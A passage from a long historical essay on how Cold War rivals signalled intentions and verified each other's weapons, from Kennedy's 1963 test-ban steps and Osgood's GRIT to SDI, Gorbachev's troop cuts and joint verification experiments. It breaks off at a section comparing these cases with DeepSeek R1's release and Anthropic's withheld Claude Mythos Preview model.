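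Khrushchev had good reason to want to protect Cuba. The United States had sponsored an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still organising sabotage on the island. Notes of a Soviet leadership meeting on 21 May 1962 record a discussion of how to help Cuba survive and a plan to install the missiles secretly and announce them afterwards. But this is also called "an offensive policy" in the notes, so Khrushchev evidently had more than defence in mind. He resented the American missiles that had recently gone into service in Turkey, and he may have wanted a stronger position in a new dispute over Berlin. Gilpatric said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the missiles in Cuba were not a major strategic move but would have greatly complicated American efforts in Berlin and NATO.

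The speech probably contributed to the decision, but less than the imbalance it described. Khrushchev would have been short of long-range missiles in 1962 even if Gilpatric had never given the speech, and American production was widening the gap every month. If Washington had kept quiet, Khrushchev might have gone on bluffing for longer and been slower to look for a real remedy. He might also have pushed harder in Berlin, believing that the bluff was working.

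Some American officers drew the opposite lesson from Cuba. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence* credits America's decisive strategic advantage, and its evident will to use it, with keeping the conflict from growing. American strength must have influenced Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the strongest example of successful pressure in these years included two assurances. Khrushchev had also put the missiles in Cuba partly because of American superiority.

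### The speech at American University

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said that a single nuclear weapon had almost ten times the explosive force of everything the Allied air forces had dropped in the Second World War. The comparison was a familiar kind, and he gave no new facts about American forces. He said those forces were designed to deter and that the United States would never start a war. He spent much of the speech asking Americans to rethink their view of the Soviet Union, and he described its losses in the war against Hitler with evident respect. He also gave a fair summary of the security dilemma.

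In his *Commencement Address at American University* (Kennedy, 1963), Kennedy announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold talks on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. He also said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

In the short run, the United States gave up almost nothing by making this promise. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests at the end of 1962, so Kennedy was not interrupting any, and he could resume testing if the Soviets did. Over a longer period, the United States would give up more. Gilpatric had told Kennedy in October 1961, in the *Letter from Gilpatric to President Kennedy*, that underground tests could not provide all the weapons-effects data the armed forces needed or allow the fastest work on very powerful bombs. When Kennedy explained in March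 1962 why he was resuming atmospheric tests, he said the country needed them mainly to develop defences against missiles, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech*. A hostile United States would have been reluctant to give up such tests for good, but it could have suspended them for a year without much regret.

The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev later told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 15 June he announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments signed an agreement to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link for use in emergencies. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and the Senate approved it in September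 by 80 votes to 19.

Some of this would have happened without the speech. Khrushchev had agreed to the test-ban talks before Kennedy announced them, and in April Soviet diplomats had accepted the idea of a hotline. The Soviets were already building fewer bombers as money moved to missiles, and nobody could check that production had stopped.

Khrushchev's acceptance of a partial ban is better evidence. In August 1962 the Soviet Union had rejected an American and British draft that also exempted underground tests. The Hoover Institution explains that Moscow thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing. The terms still favoured the West in July 1963, as those of Atoms for Peace and Open Skies had, but this time Moscow agreed. It risked much less by agreeing, because each country could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's borders,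 so the treaty needed no inspectors, and both could go on improving their weapons underground.

### Osgood's graduated steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, had been arguing for a policy of this kind for several years, and he explained it to Tocsin, a Harvard peace group, five days before Gilpatric's speech. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports his argument that every hostile move in the Cold War drew a matching one, and that friendly moves could be matched in the same way. His example was from early 1961, when the Soviets released American airmen from an RB-47 reconnaissance plane, Kennedy confirmed that U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had stopped, and newspapers in both countries became noticeably friendlier. Osgood also suggested making the American early warning system work in both directions,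 so that the Soviets could see that no attack was coming.

He described the scheme in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. One side takes a small conciliatory step without first negotiating for anything in return, invites the other to respond, and takes larger steps if it does. The left-hand column of the table paraphrases six of his rules, as quoted from the book in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine in Portland, Oregon.

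| Osgood's rule | Purpose | Washington's conduct in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the risk of each step only as far as the opponent has responded | Limits the loss if the opponent takes advantage | It began with a halt to tests that neither side was conducting, and later steps were hardly riskier |
| Vary the steps in kind and place, including science, trade, culture and law | Stops one dispute from blocking everything | It agreed to the hotline and in October approved a sale of wheat |
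| Do not let the opponent predict the next step | Gives the opponent no time to prepare a way of dismissing it | Few officials saw the speech before Kennedy gave it |
| Be sincere | Both allies and enemies soon notice a trick | It turned the halt into a treaty |
| Announce each step before taking it, as part of a declared policy, and invite a response | Tells the opponent what the step means and what would count as an answer | Kennedy made the halt public and linked it to restraint by others |
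| Continue for a considerable time, whatever the opponent does at first | Gives a suspicious opponent repeated evidence | The halt was conditional from the start, and Washington slowed down in the autumn |

Osgood meant that a state should keep offering small steps even if it gets no answer, but save the dangerous ones for an opponent that has begun to respond. This reconciles the first rule, which makes the steps depend on the opponent's response, with the last, which does not. He also ruled out any step that would weaken the country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack or resist a conventional one. GRIT was therefore compatible with a great deal of military strength, and Osgood thought a secure deterrent made the early risks bearable.

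The problem with this caution, as in Kydd's model, is that a hostile state could take the same small steps. Osgood relied on repeated steps of increasing risk to make up for this. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study of three later cases, recommends that states hoping for a response choose steps that involve sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and that they act when both sides are at similar stages of military modernisation. Kennedy's halt met the second condition better than the first, because both countries had just completed their tests.

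Bidgood and Revill also advise telling the other side about a step privately before announcing it, so that the other side does not dismiss it as propaganda. Osgood, by contrast, wanted the opponent to be unable to predict the step. The 1963 episode gives each view some support, because Khrushchev had some private contact with the White House about a test ban but did not know what Kennedy would say.

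### Etzioni's test

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni used these months to test a milder version of Osgood's theory, in which a state makes mainly psychological gestures and gives up little military power. The theory predicts that the rival will respond in kind, tension will fall, and the two sides will then find it easier to negotiate. Etzioni followed the exchange of gestures from June until the autumn and found roughly this pattern.

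He also explained why the thaw stalled. In the passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, he wrote that the administration thought public hopes were getting out of hand, that allies, above all West Germany, objected "more and more bitterly," and that an election year was approaching. The Russians had also begun to offer initiatives of their own, and Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood. Moscow made more proposals than the United States wanted to accept, whereas critics of unilateral steps usually warn that the rival will take the concession and offer nothing in return.

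It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had not heard of GRIT until shortly before the article appeared, and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind after the speech. Matthew Bunn of Harvard writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Both could be right, since Kennedy could have read the book without Bundy knowing about it. But if Bundy was right about the planning, Kennedy took the first step of a graduated scheme without having the later ones ready, and the episode tests only the beginning of Osgood's theory.

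Bunn thinks Etzioni stopped looking too early. He says the two governments took further matching steps, including cuts in the production of bomb material, in defence budgets and in troops in Central Europe, and that some of these steps came under President Johnson. These cuts were more substantial than a promise not to test, which fits Osgood's expectation that the steps would grow.

Etzioni studied a single case, which he chose after it had turned out well. He had no comparison case in which an American president made the same speech without the missile crisis, or stayed silent after it. Psychologists later tested the scheme in controlled laboratory games, but not with leaders who commanded nuclear forces.

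### The missile crisis and the Soviet build-up

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most serious rival explanation for the thaw. Both leaders had seen how easily they could lose control, and both had reason to want a calmer relationship before Kennedy spoke at American University. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the treaty would probably not have come about without the shock of the crisis. The essay also emphasizes that Khrushchev was politically desperate for relief from the cost of the arms race so that he could raise Soviet living standards. A 2013 column in The Daily Item, *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone*, credits the standing Kennedy had gained in the crisis, which protected him from the charge of weakness.

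The crisis does not fully explain the test ban. Khrushchev and Kennedy failed to agree on one for more than seven months afterward, mainly because they could not settle how many inspections a full ban would need. The crisis gave them a motive, and the speech probably helped them act on it. A similar speech cannot be counted on to work as well between governments that have not just frightened each other.

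The thaw also did very little to slow the Soviet missile programme. After the crisis a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the American John McCloy that the Soviet Union would never let itself get caught like that again. In March 1963, three months before Kennedy's speech, the Soviet leadership approved the development of the UR-100, a light intercontinental missile later produced in the hundreds. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time of the crisis, but by about 1970 it had passed the American total of 1,054. Nuclear testing also continued, and the United States has conducted most of its tests since 1963, nearly all of them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a vigorous underground testing programme a condition of supporting the treaty.

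In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara said the United States had built more missiles than it needed because in 1961 it could not be sure how many the Soviets would build, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. If he was right, the Soviets were responding mainly to the Minuteman and Polaris missiles that Gilpatric had promised at Hot Springs. The United States kept building those missiles while it offered restraint on nuclear tests.

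### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

Between the two speeches the administration also disclosed how it guarded against accidental and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit American nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. In December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described American precautions at an arms control conference at the University of Michigan. The administration hoped that Moscow would hear about the locks and adopt something similar, because a missile fired by a Soviet officer without orders would have been a disaster for Americans too.

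This disclosure needed less trust than the others because the Soviet Union could benefit from the idea whatever it thought of American intentions. Moscow could also learn little about those intentions from it, since a United States that planned to attack would also have wanted to prevent a Soviet accident. Talking about the locks carried some risk, because a rival that knows a weapon needs a code may try to kill the people who hold the code or cut their communications. McNaughton limited that risk by explaining the principle without revealing the design. Soviet engineers later developed their own locks, though it is hard to say how much they owed to American hints.

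The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this and later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He finds that a state can share simple safety technologies with a rival fairly easily, because a general description is enough. Complex ones depend on practical know-how that engineers can pass on only by working closely together, and that work may expose how the weapons are built. Governments therefore succeed in sharing complex technologies only where technical experts on the two sides already have strong relationships. The distinction also matters for sharing methods of making AI safe.

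American and Russian weapons scientists built such relationships around the end of the Cold War, and in the 1990s they worked together to secure Russian nuclear material. When China asked about locks for nuclear weapons in the same decade, the United States reportedly refused. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its arsenal but held back its more advanced locks. Pakistani officials were wary of those locks anyway, because they feared a hidden switch might let Washington disable the weapons.

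## Reagan's offer to share missile defences and Gorbachev's cuts, 1983–91

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to develop a defence against nuclear missiles, and he later offered to share it with the Soviet Union. The offer depended on technology that did not yet exist and on future presidents keeping his promise. Soviet leaders did not believe him. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops whether or not the West did anything in return. Some American officials doubted his motives too, but they could watch the tanks leave Eastern Europe.

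### A defence that could help an attacker

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) said that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but that he wanted a safer basis for peace. He conceded that others could see a combination of defences and offensive weapons as a sign of an aggressive policy. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars.

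A missile shield could look aggressive because it may be far too weak to stop a full attack but strong enough to stop the retaliation after a first strike. Suppose a shield can destroy 500 warheads. If an enemy attacks with 6,000, then 5,500 still get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and leaves its enemy with only 500 warheads, the shield could stop them all.

American analysts reasoned in the same way about Soviet defences. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, by the arms control researcher Podvig, quotes an intelligence estimate from the time that Soviet defences would probably do poorly against a full American attack but would have considerable value against a weakened retaliation. Soviet leaders also saw the United States building more accurate missiles and preparing to station new ones in Europe, where they could reach Soviet territory in minutes. To them,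 SDI looked like part of a coordinated attempt to overturn the nuclear balance.

### The offer to share

Within days of the speech, Reagan suggested that a future president could offer the same defence to the Soviet Union. Around the time of the Geneva summit of November 1985, he also offered to open American laboratories so that Soviet experts could see that the work did not involve offensive weapons. American scientists would visit Soviet laboratories doing similar research, so Moscow would have had to show its own work on laser weapons. Visitors could have learned what the scientists were working on, but not what a later government would build with it.

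Reagan made the offer more formal when he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said he would agree immediately to a treaty that committed the United States to share the benefits of missile defence. The two countries would also eliminate all their offensive ballistic missiles. He argued that nobody could then fear a first strike by a country with missile defences, and that the defences would protect both countries against cheating, third countries and madmen. He reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to put its nuclear weapons under international control when no other country had any. This can't have reassured Gorbachev much, since Soviet officials had seen that offer, the Baruch Plan, as a way of preserving the American lead.

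Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing missile defences seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviets "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories." Giving away the products of its high technology would be a second American Revolution, he said, and it would not happen. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought the United States would keep the benefits from others. Gorbachev answered that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

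### Why Moscow could not rely on the promise

Reagan may well have been sincere, but he would leave office in January 1989. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that neither side was likely to deploy even prototypes of the most advanced weapons, such as lasers, before about 2000. Americans would elect a president three times before then. If each new president had a 70 percent chance of keeping Reagan's promise, the chance that all three would keep it was about 34 percent. The weapons would also have to work, and Congress would have to allow them to be shared with the Soviet Union.

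A treaty could have constrained later presidents to some extent. But Reagan was also asking Gorbachev to let new provisions override parts of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two countries had agreed to limit missile defences. Gorbachev called that treaty the only brake on very dangerous developments, and he had little reason to trust a new agreement from a president who wanted to loosen the existing one. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty under a president who had taken no part in the Reykjavik talks.

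American export policy also contradicted the offer. Washington and its allies restricted the sale of advanced equipment to Communist countries, and in 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. These controls gave Moscow years of evidence that Washington was unwilling to share technology. Relaxing them, even for milk factories, would have provided some evidence to the contrary.

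Even a benign United States would have found it hard to keep its promise to share missile defences. Engineers who knew exactly how the shield worked could have designed missiles to get past it, so sharing the technology might have ruined the defence for both countries. Yoder's work on reassurance suggests that a promise is weak evidence of good intentions if even a well-meaning state would struggle to keep it.

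Gorbachev proposed a different assurance. Both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and confine work on new defences to laboratories while they cut their offensive forces. The limit would have bound the United States right away, and Soviet radars and satellites could have watched for tests in space. Reagan refused because he thought the limit would cripple the programme, and Gorbachev withdrew the large concessions he had offered on offensive weapons. The National Security Archive (2006) concludes that a deal to abolish nuclear weapons would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side yet had.

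### How the Soviet Union responded to SDI

Podvig reconstructed the Soviet response mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. He found that Soviet military planners hardly took SDI into account before about 1985, but that the defence industry saw a chance to win support for its own projects. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research packages, one for ground-based missile defences and one for weapons in space. They were meant to provide the necessary technology by 1995 in case the country decided to build its own layered defence. Many of the projects in the packages had begun years earlier.

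Gorbachev was therefore not entirely frank when he told Reagan at Reykjavik that the Soviets would not proceed with strategic defence. His government had not committed to deploying a new system, but it was paying for research into one.

One of the projects, Skif, shows how arms control talks could restrain the Soviet Union's own programmes. Skif was a spacecraft meant to carry a laser for attacking satellites, and in 1985 the government ordered a mock-up for an early launch. After Reykjavik, such a test could have embarrassed a government that was campaigning against weapons in space. In February 1987 officials cancelled the onboard experiments that resembled weapons tests, and the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, approved the launch only at the last moment. The spacecraft took off on 15 May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. By September engineers had stopped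 work on its successor.

The Soviets soon turned to cheaper ways of defeating an American shield. Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. Engineers studied ways to shorten the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight when a missile is easiest to hit, and to spin the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. One design gave the very large SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so the defence would have faced eight targets early in the flight instead of one. Other projects were for weapons that would attack the American satellites directly. Most of this work relied on proven technology and was relatively inexpensive.

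The Soviet Union never put the missile changes into service, but kept them as contingency plans in case the talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Podvig argues that these plans still gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop demanding limits on SDI in return for arms cuts. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles and did not limit SDI.

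Moscow's fears therefore eased mostly because it came to expect the shield to be less effective. Reagan had tried to change Moscow's view of American intentions, but there is little sign that he succeeded. Podvig concludes that SDI impeded arms control and encouraged new Soviet weapons projects, some of which continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2004 Russia tested a gliding warhead from one of these projects and presented it as a response to new American missile defences.

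Kataev's papers may give too much weight to the defence industry's view, and they cannot show everything Gorbachev privately feared. Some people who worked on SDI see its effects differently. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt it had played some role in ending the Cold War. SDI did give Gorbachev a reason to negotiate, but he had other reasons to want arms cuts, and the dispute over SDI had wrecked the most ambitious attempt to agree on them.

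### Gorbachev's cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev announced his cuts at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. The Associated Press' *U.N. Address* (1988) contains the Soviet Mission's English text of the speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, written the next month, compared some of his figures with independent estimates of Soviet strength. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* gave an estimate for the armed forces as a whole.

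| Where | What Gorbachev promised to cut | Estimated strength before the cuts | Share cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Soviet armed forces | 500,000 troops within two years | 5,096,000 | About 10% |
| East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | 50,000 troops | About 500,000 | About 10% |
| The same three countries | Six tank divisions, withdrawn and disbanded by 1991 | 14 in Eastern Europe | About 43% |
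| The same three countries | 5,000 tanks | Not given | – |
| Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union | 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft | Not given | – |

The kinds of forces Gorbachev cut revealed more about Soviet intentions than the total did. In Eastern Europe, he was withdrawing a tenth of the troops but more than two fifths of the tank divisions. He also promised to remove assault troops and river-crossing units. To invade West Germany, a Soviet army would have needed these forces to break through NATO's defences quickly and cross several rivers before American reinforcements arrived. They were much less important for holding off an attack from the West. Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, promised that the remaining divisions would become "unambiguously defensive."

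These cuts were a costly signal because a Soviet Union that planned to attack would have been very reluctant to make them, while one that wanted only to defend itself could do without the forces it gave up. In his work on the security dilemma, Jervis made the related point that when a state can choose weapons that are useful for defence but poor for attack, others can learn something about its aims from its choice. Soldiers and rifles are useful for both attack and defence, so withdrawing 50,000 troops at random would have been much weaker evidence of defensive aims.

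Western governments could also watch the cuts happen, because American satellites regularly photographed Soviet bases and a tank division is difficult to hide. The Soviet Union could have sent the tanks back, but re-forming and training the disbanded divisions would have taken time, and the preparations would have warned NATO. The cuts were thus a partial foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes a feared act impossible or very hard instead of just giving a state more to lose by it. The Soviet Union could still have fought a war in Europe, but winning one by surprise would have been harder.

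Gorbachev also gave up political control of Eastern Europe. He told the United Nations that freedom of choice was a universal principle with no exceptions, and the troops he was withdrawing had helped keep Communist governments there in power. When those governments fell in 1989, Soviet forces did not intervene. This was even stronger evidence of peaceful intent than the speech, because a Soviet leader who wanted to keep the option of attacking the West would hardly have let the Warsaw Pact collapse.

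### What Gorbachev hid, and what Washington made of the cuts

The Soviet decision was less open than the announcement. Gorbachev's advisers had first considered cutting 500,000 troops as part of a mutual reduction. In late October 1988 he decided to make the cut unilaterally, according to the National Security Archive (2008), which published Soviet records of the discussions. He wanted the speech announcing the cut to undo the effect of Winston Churchill's 1946 "Iron Curtain" address. When he presented the idea to the Politburo on 3 November, he gave no figures, partly because he expected the armed forces to resist.

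Gorbachev was also afraid of revealing how much the Soviet Union spent on its military. He told the Politburo that it spent more than twice as much as the United States, and that his whole new foreign policy would "go to hell" if others learned this. In December he again opposed publishing details that might expose Soviet spending. He was therefore offering reassurance while hiding part of the strength that made it necessary. The cuts were still informative because Western governments could compare them with the Soviet forces they had already counted.

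American analysts had not expected Gorbachev's cuts. An intelligence estimate in November had predicted that Moscow would prefer to bargain for mutual reductions. On the day of the speech, Douglas MacEachin, the head of the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, was telling a Senate committee that stories of very large cuts were unfounded when news arrived that Gorbachev would cut 500,000 troops. MacEachin admitted that if his analysts had predicted such a cut a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy."

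President-elect George H. W. Bush asked for time to review policy. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought Gorbachev had mostly created a mood of optimism, which might weaken the West's resolve without changing much. American intelligence analysts were divided in an April 1989 estimate. Some thought the Soviets wanted a break from the competition and might become aggressive again once their economy recovered. Others thought Gorbachev had fundamentally changed how the country understood its interests. The National Security Archive finds that Soviet records prove the second group right, and regrets that Washington lost at least a year in which it could have made deep arms cuts.

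The sceptics' caution was more reasonable in early 1989 than it looks now. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that the Soviet Union was running short of young men to recruit, and that even after the cuts it would have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States. It also asked whether Moscow would dismiss combat troops or only construction workers in uniform. Gorbachev had partly answered that question by naming the tank divisions that would go, but this would mean little until they had gone. Even a sincere Gorbachev could lose power, as he nearly did in the attempted coup of August 1991.

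### Did economic weakness end the race?

The most serious alternative explanation for Gorbachev's cuts is that the Soviet Union could not afford to keep up the arms race. Its economy was growing slowly, and its military took an enormous share of the country's output. One version gives Reagan much of the credit. Podvig cites Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) as an example of the argument that the United States forced the Soviet Union into a competition it could not sustain, with SDI central to the strategy. On this view, Gorbachev was retreating because he had lost, and talk of reassurance only made the retreat look generous.

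There is good evidence that money influenced Gorbachev's cuts, and a rich and growing Soviet Union would probably have kept more tanks. Gorbachev complained about the military burden in private, where he had no reason to impress Americans. MacEachin had predicted that Gorbachev would have to cut the military's share of Soviet resources, though he did not foresee the size of the cut.

The evidence that SDI caused the economic strain is much weaker. Podvig found that most projects in the Soviet response to SDI either already existed or never went beyond research on paper, and that they added little to military spending. He also found that economic arguments became prominent in internal Soviet debates only around 1988, after the main decisions about SDI. Soviet military spending was a heavy burden long before 1983, and earlier leaders had accepted it.

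Economic weakness also does not explain some of Gorbachev's choices. He gave up forward tank divisions and asked for nothing in return. A government that only wanted to save money could have dismissed its construction troops and retired its oldest equipment. It could also have bargained for Western cuts, as the CIA expected, because the Soviet Union's large army in Europe was one of the few things it had to trade. Gorbachev's advisers had told him that such a step would impress Western opinion and speed up talks with the new administration, so reassurance was part of the purpose.

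The two explanations partly answer different questions. Economic pressure helps to explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the race, but the United States had to decide whether it was safe to stop competing with a country that still had thousands of nuclear warheads. Kydd used the end of the Cold War as his main historical example of reassurance. Analysts who suspected that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space thought the weak Soviet economy was the reason to be careful. That weakness made his signals harder to interpret, because a hostile but bankrupt state would also have cut something, but it would have been much less likely to start with the forces it needed for an attack.

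### Measuring each other's weapons

While the politicians argued about intentions, American and Soviet scientists were finding ways to check specific facts. At Reykjavik, Reagan had asked Gorbachev to accept an American method of measuring underground nuclear explosions, and said he would then ratify two treaties from the 1970s that limited such explosions to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. His administration suspected that the Soviets had exceeded the limit, although some seismologists thought the administration was misreading the evidence.

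A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), had already begun to show what the Soviets might allow. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) describes how the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up three earthquake-monitoring stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, beginning in July 1986. In 1987 the two groups set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons nearby to show how small a blast the stations could detect. The next year they set up three more around the American test site in Nevada. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC senior scientist, organised the American side.

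The two governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988, Soviet specialists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The American method, called CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole close to the buried bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the near end, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. Scientists use this to work out the shock wave's speed through the rock, and then the force of the explosion. Both sides also recorded the tremors at distant stations.

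Each government let the other side's experts work at one of its most secret sites, but kept the design of its bomb hidden. The visitors needed to know only how powerful the explosion was and what kind of rock surrounded it. In 1990 the two countries signed new rules for checking the treaties and finally brought both into force.

The next experiment concerned cruise missiles on ships. The Soviets wanted to limit these weapons in a treaty on long-range forces, while American negotiators wanted to leave them out. A cruise missile with a nuclear warhead could look identical to one without, so inspectors would need another way to tell them apart. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let American scientists measure the radiation from a live warhead on the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The weapons designer Yuli Khariton strongly objected, but Gorbachev reportedly ordered the navy to provide the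 warhead.

Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, explain how the American test worked. Radioactive materials give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a sensitive detector can identify them without anyone opening the missile. The scientists placed a detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead, and found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. They estimated that the detector could probably have identified these from up to four metres away. It might have missed them at greater distances, or if heavy metal had surrounded the warhead.

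| | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Black Sea experiment, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Both governments | The Soviet government and Academy of Sciences, with the NRDC |
| What the visitors measured | The force of one nuclear explosion at each country's test site | Radiation from one Soviet warhead |
| What the hosts kept hidden | The design of the bomb | The size, shape and internal design of the warhead |
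| Main restriction | Measurements from outside the bomb | An official limit of ten minutes beside the warhead |
| Equal access | Yes | No: the United States opened no warship |

The Soviets removed all the other missiles from the ship, and an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, stood over the Americans to enforce the time limit. Cochran and Fetter nevertheless collected about 24 minutes of data by adding calibration periods before the official count began. This improved their measurements, but it was risky, because their hosts were testing whether Americans would respect agreed limits.

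The readings also revealed more than anyone intended. The Americans found a trace of uranium-232, which showed that the Soviets had made the warhead from uranium once used in a reactor. Fetter and colleagues thought a short measurement could not expose the details of a design, but Russian weapons laboratories later disagreed. Cochran heard that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had compared the data with a library of American designs and worked out the warhead's general type. He did not think this harmed Soviet security, but the episode shows that hosts cannot judge what a measurement reveals unless they know what the visitors can compare it with.

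The Soviet scientists disclosed a capability of their own. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes a helicopter that flew past the *Slava* and found its warhead with a neutron detector from about 70 metres, much farther than the American instrument could. Some months later, Soviet scientists told Cochran that such helicopters had been spying on American ships and could count the unshielded nuclear warheads on deck.

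The US government had opposed the experiment. Its navy refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, and feared that the Soviets would demand similar access. The *Slava* visit therefore reassured only the American side. But it gave Soviet officials a chance to talk informally with the American visitors about taking short-range nuclear weapons off ships altogether.

### The withdrawals of autumn 1991

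Cochran passed this idea to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In December 1989 Powell replied that storing the weapons ashore did not fit the way the navy operated, and that reloading them during a crisis could alarm others. He also objected that nobody had found an effective way to verify such an agreement.

Less than two years later, the United States did it without verification. On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the navy would remove its short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships, along with its nuclear cruise missiles, and store them in the United States. He also promised to bring home and destroy the army's nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar promises. The Soviet Union would remove its short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and submarines and destroy some of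 them. He also challenged the United States to agree to destroy all naval nuclear weapons.

The exchange took eight days, while the treaty on long-range weapons that the two governments signed that July had taken nine years. It resembled Osgood's graduated steps, except that the first step was large. Conditions were also unusually favourable. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the United States no longer needed nuclear artillery to stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. After the August coup, both governments also feared losing track of Soviet warheads as the country broke up. Bush wanted to give Gorbachev a reason to collect them quickly, without waiting for a treaty.

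This made the American withdrawals a weaker signal of good intentions than they seemed. A hostile United States could have made many of the same cuts, because the weapons had lost much of their purpose and, even without them, its navy was stronger than the Soviet one. But neither side needed to trust the other much, because each still had thousands of long-range warheads to deter an attack and would benefit from having fewer small nuclear weapons scattered among ships and army units, whatever the other side did.

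Cochran says that both sides carried out the pledges over about the next two years. American officials later complained that Russia had not met all its commitments on weapons for ground forces, and Russia rejected the complaint. No inspector had counted the warheads when they left service, so neither government could prove its case. Cochran thinks the two countries should have agreed to check the withdrawals, storage and dismantlement from the start, because early checks give each side more reason to believe later declarations of how many warheads remain.

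## Frontier AI, 2025–26: DeepSeek R1, Claude Mythos Preview and the US–China talks

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic described an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find serious weaknesses in widely used software, and said it would not release the model to the public. It shared Mythos with a small group of companies and organisations, none of them Chinese. By late September the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. In November, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US government tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips.

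In the Cold War cases, the government that revealed its strength usually made the offer too. Here a private company made the main disclosure, the two governments made their offers months later, and there is little sign that anyone coordinated these steps.

### DeepSeek R1

China had surprised the United States the year before. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a leading American model of the same kind, in mathematics and programming. It also published a paper on its methods and the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone could download R1, change it and sell products based on it.

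Releasing R1's weights was a more thorough disclosure than any in the Cold War, because American engineers could run the model on their own computers and test DeepSeek's claims themselves. By releasing them, DeepSeek also shared the capability itself, and it could not take the weights back once others had copied them.

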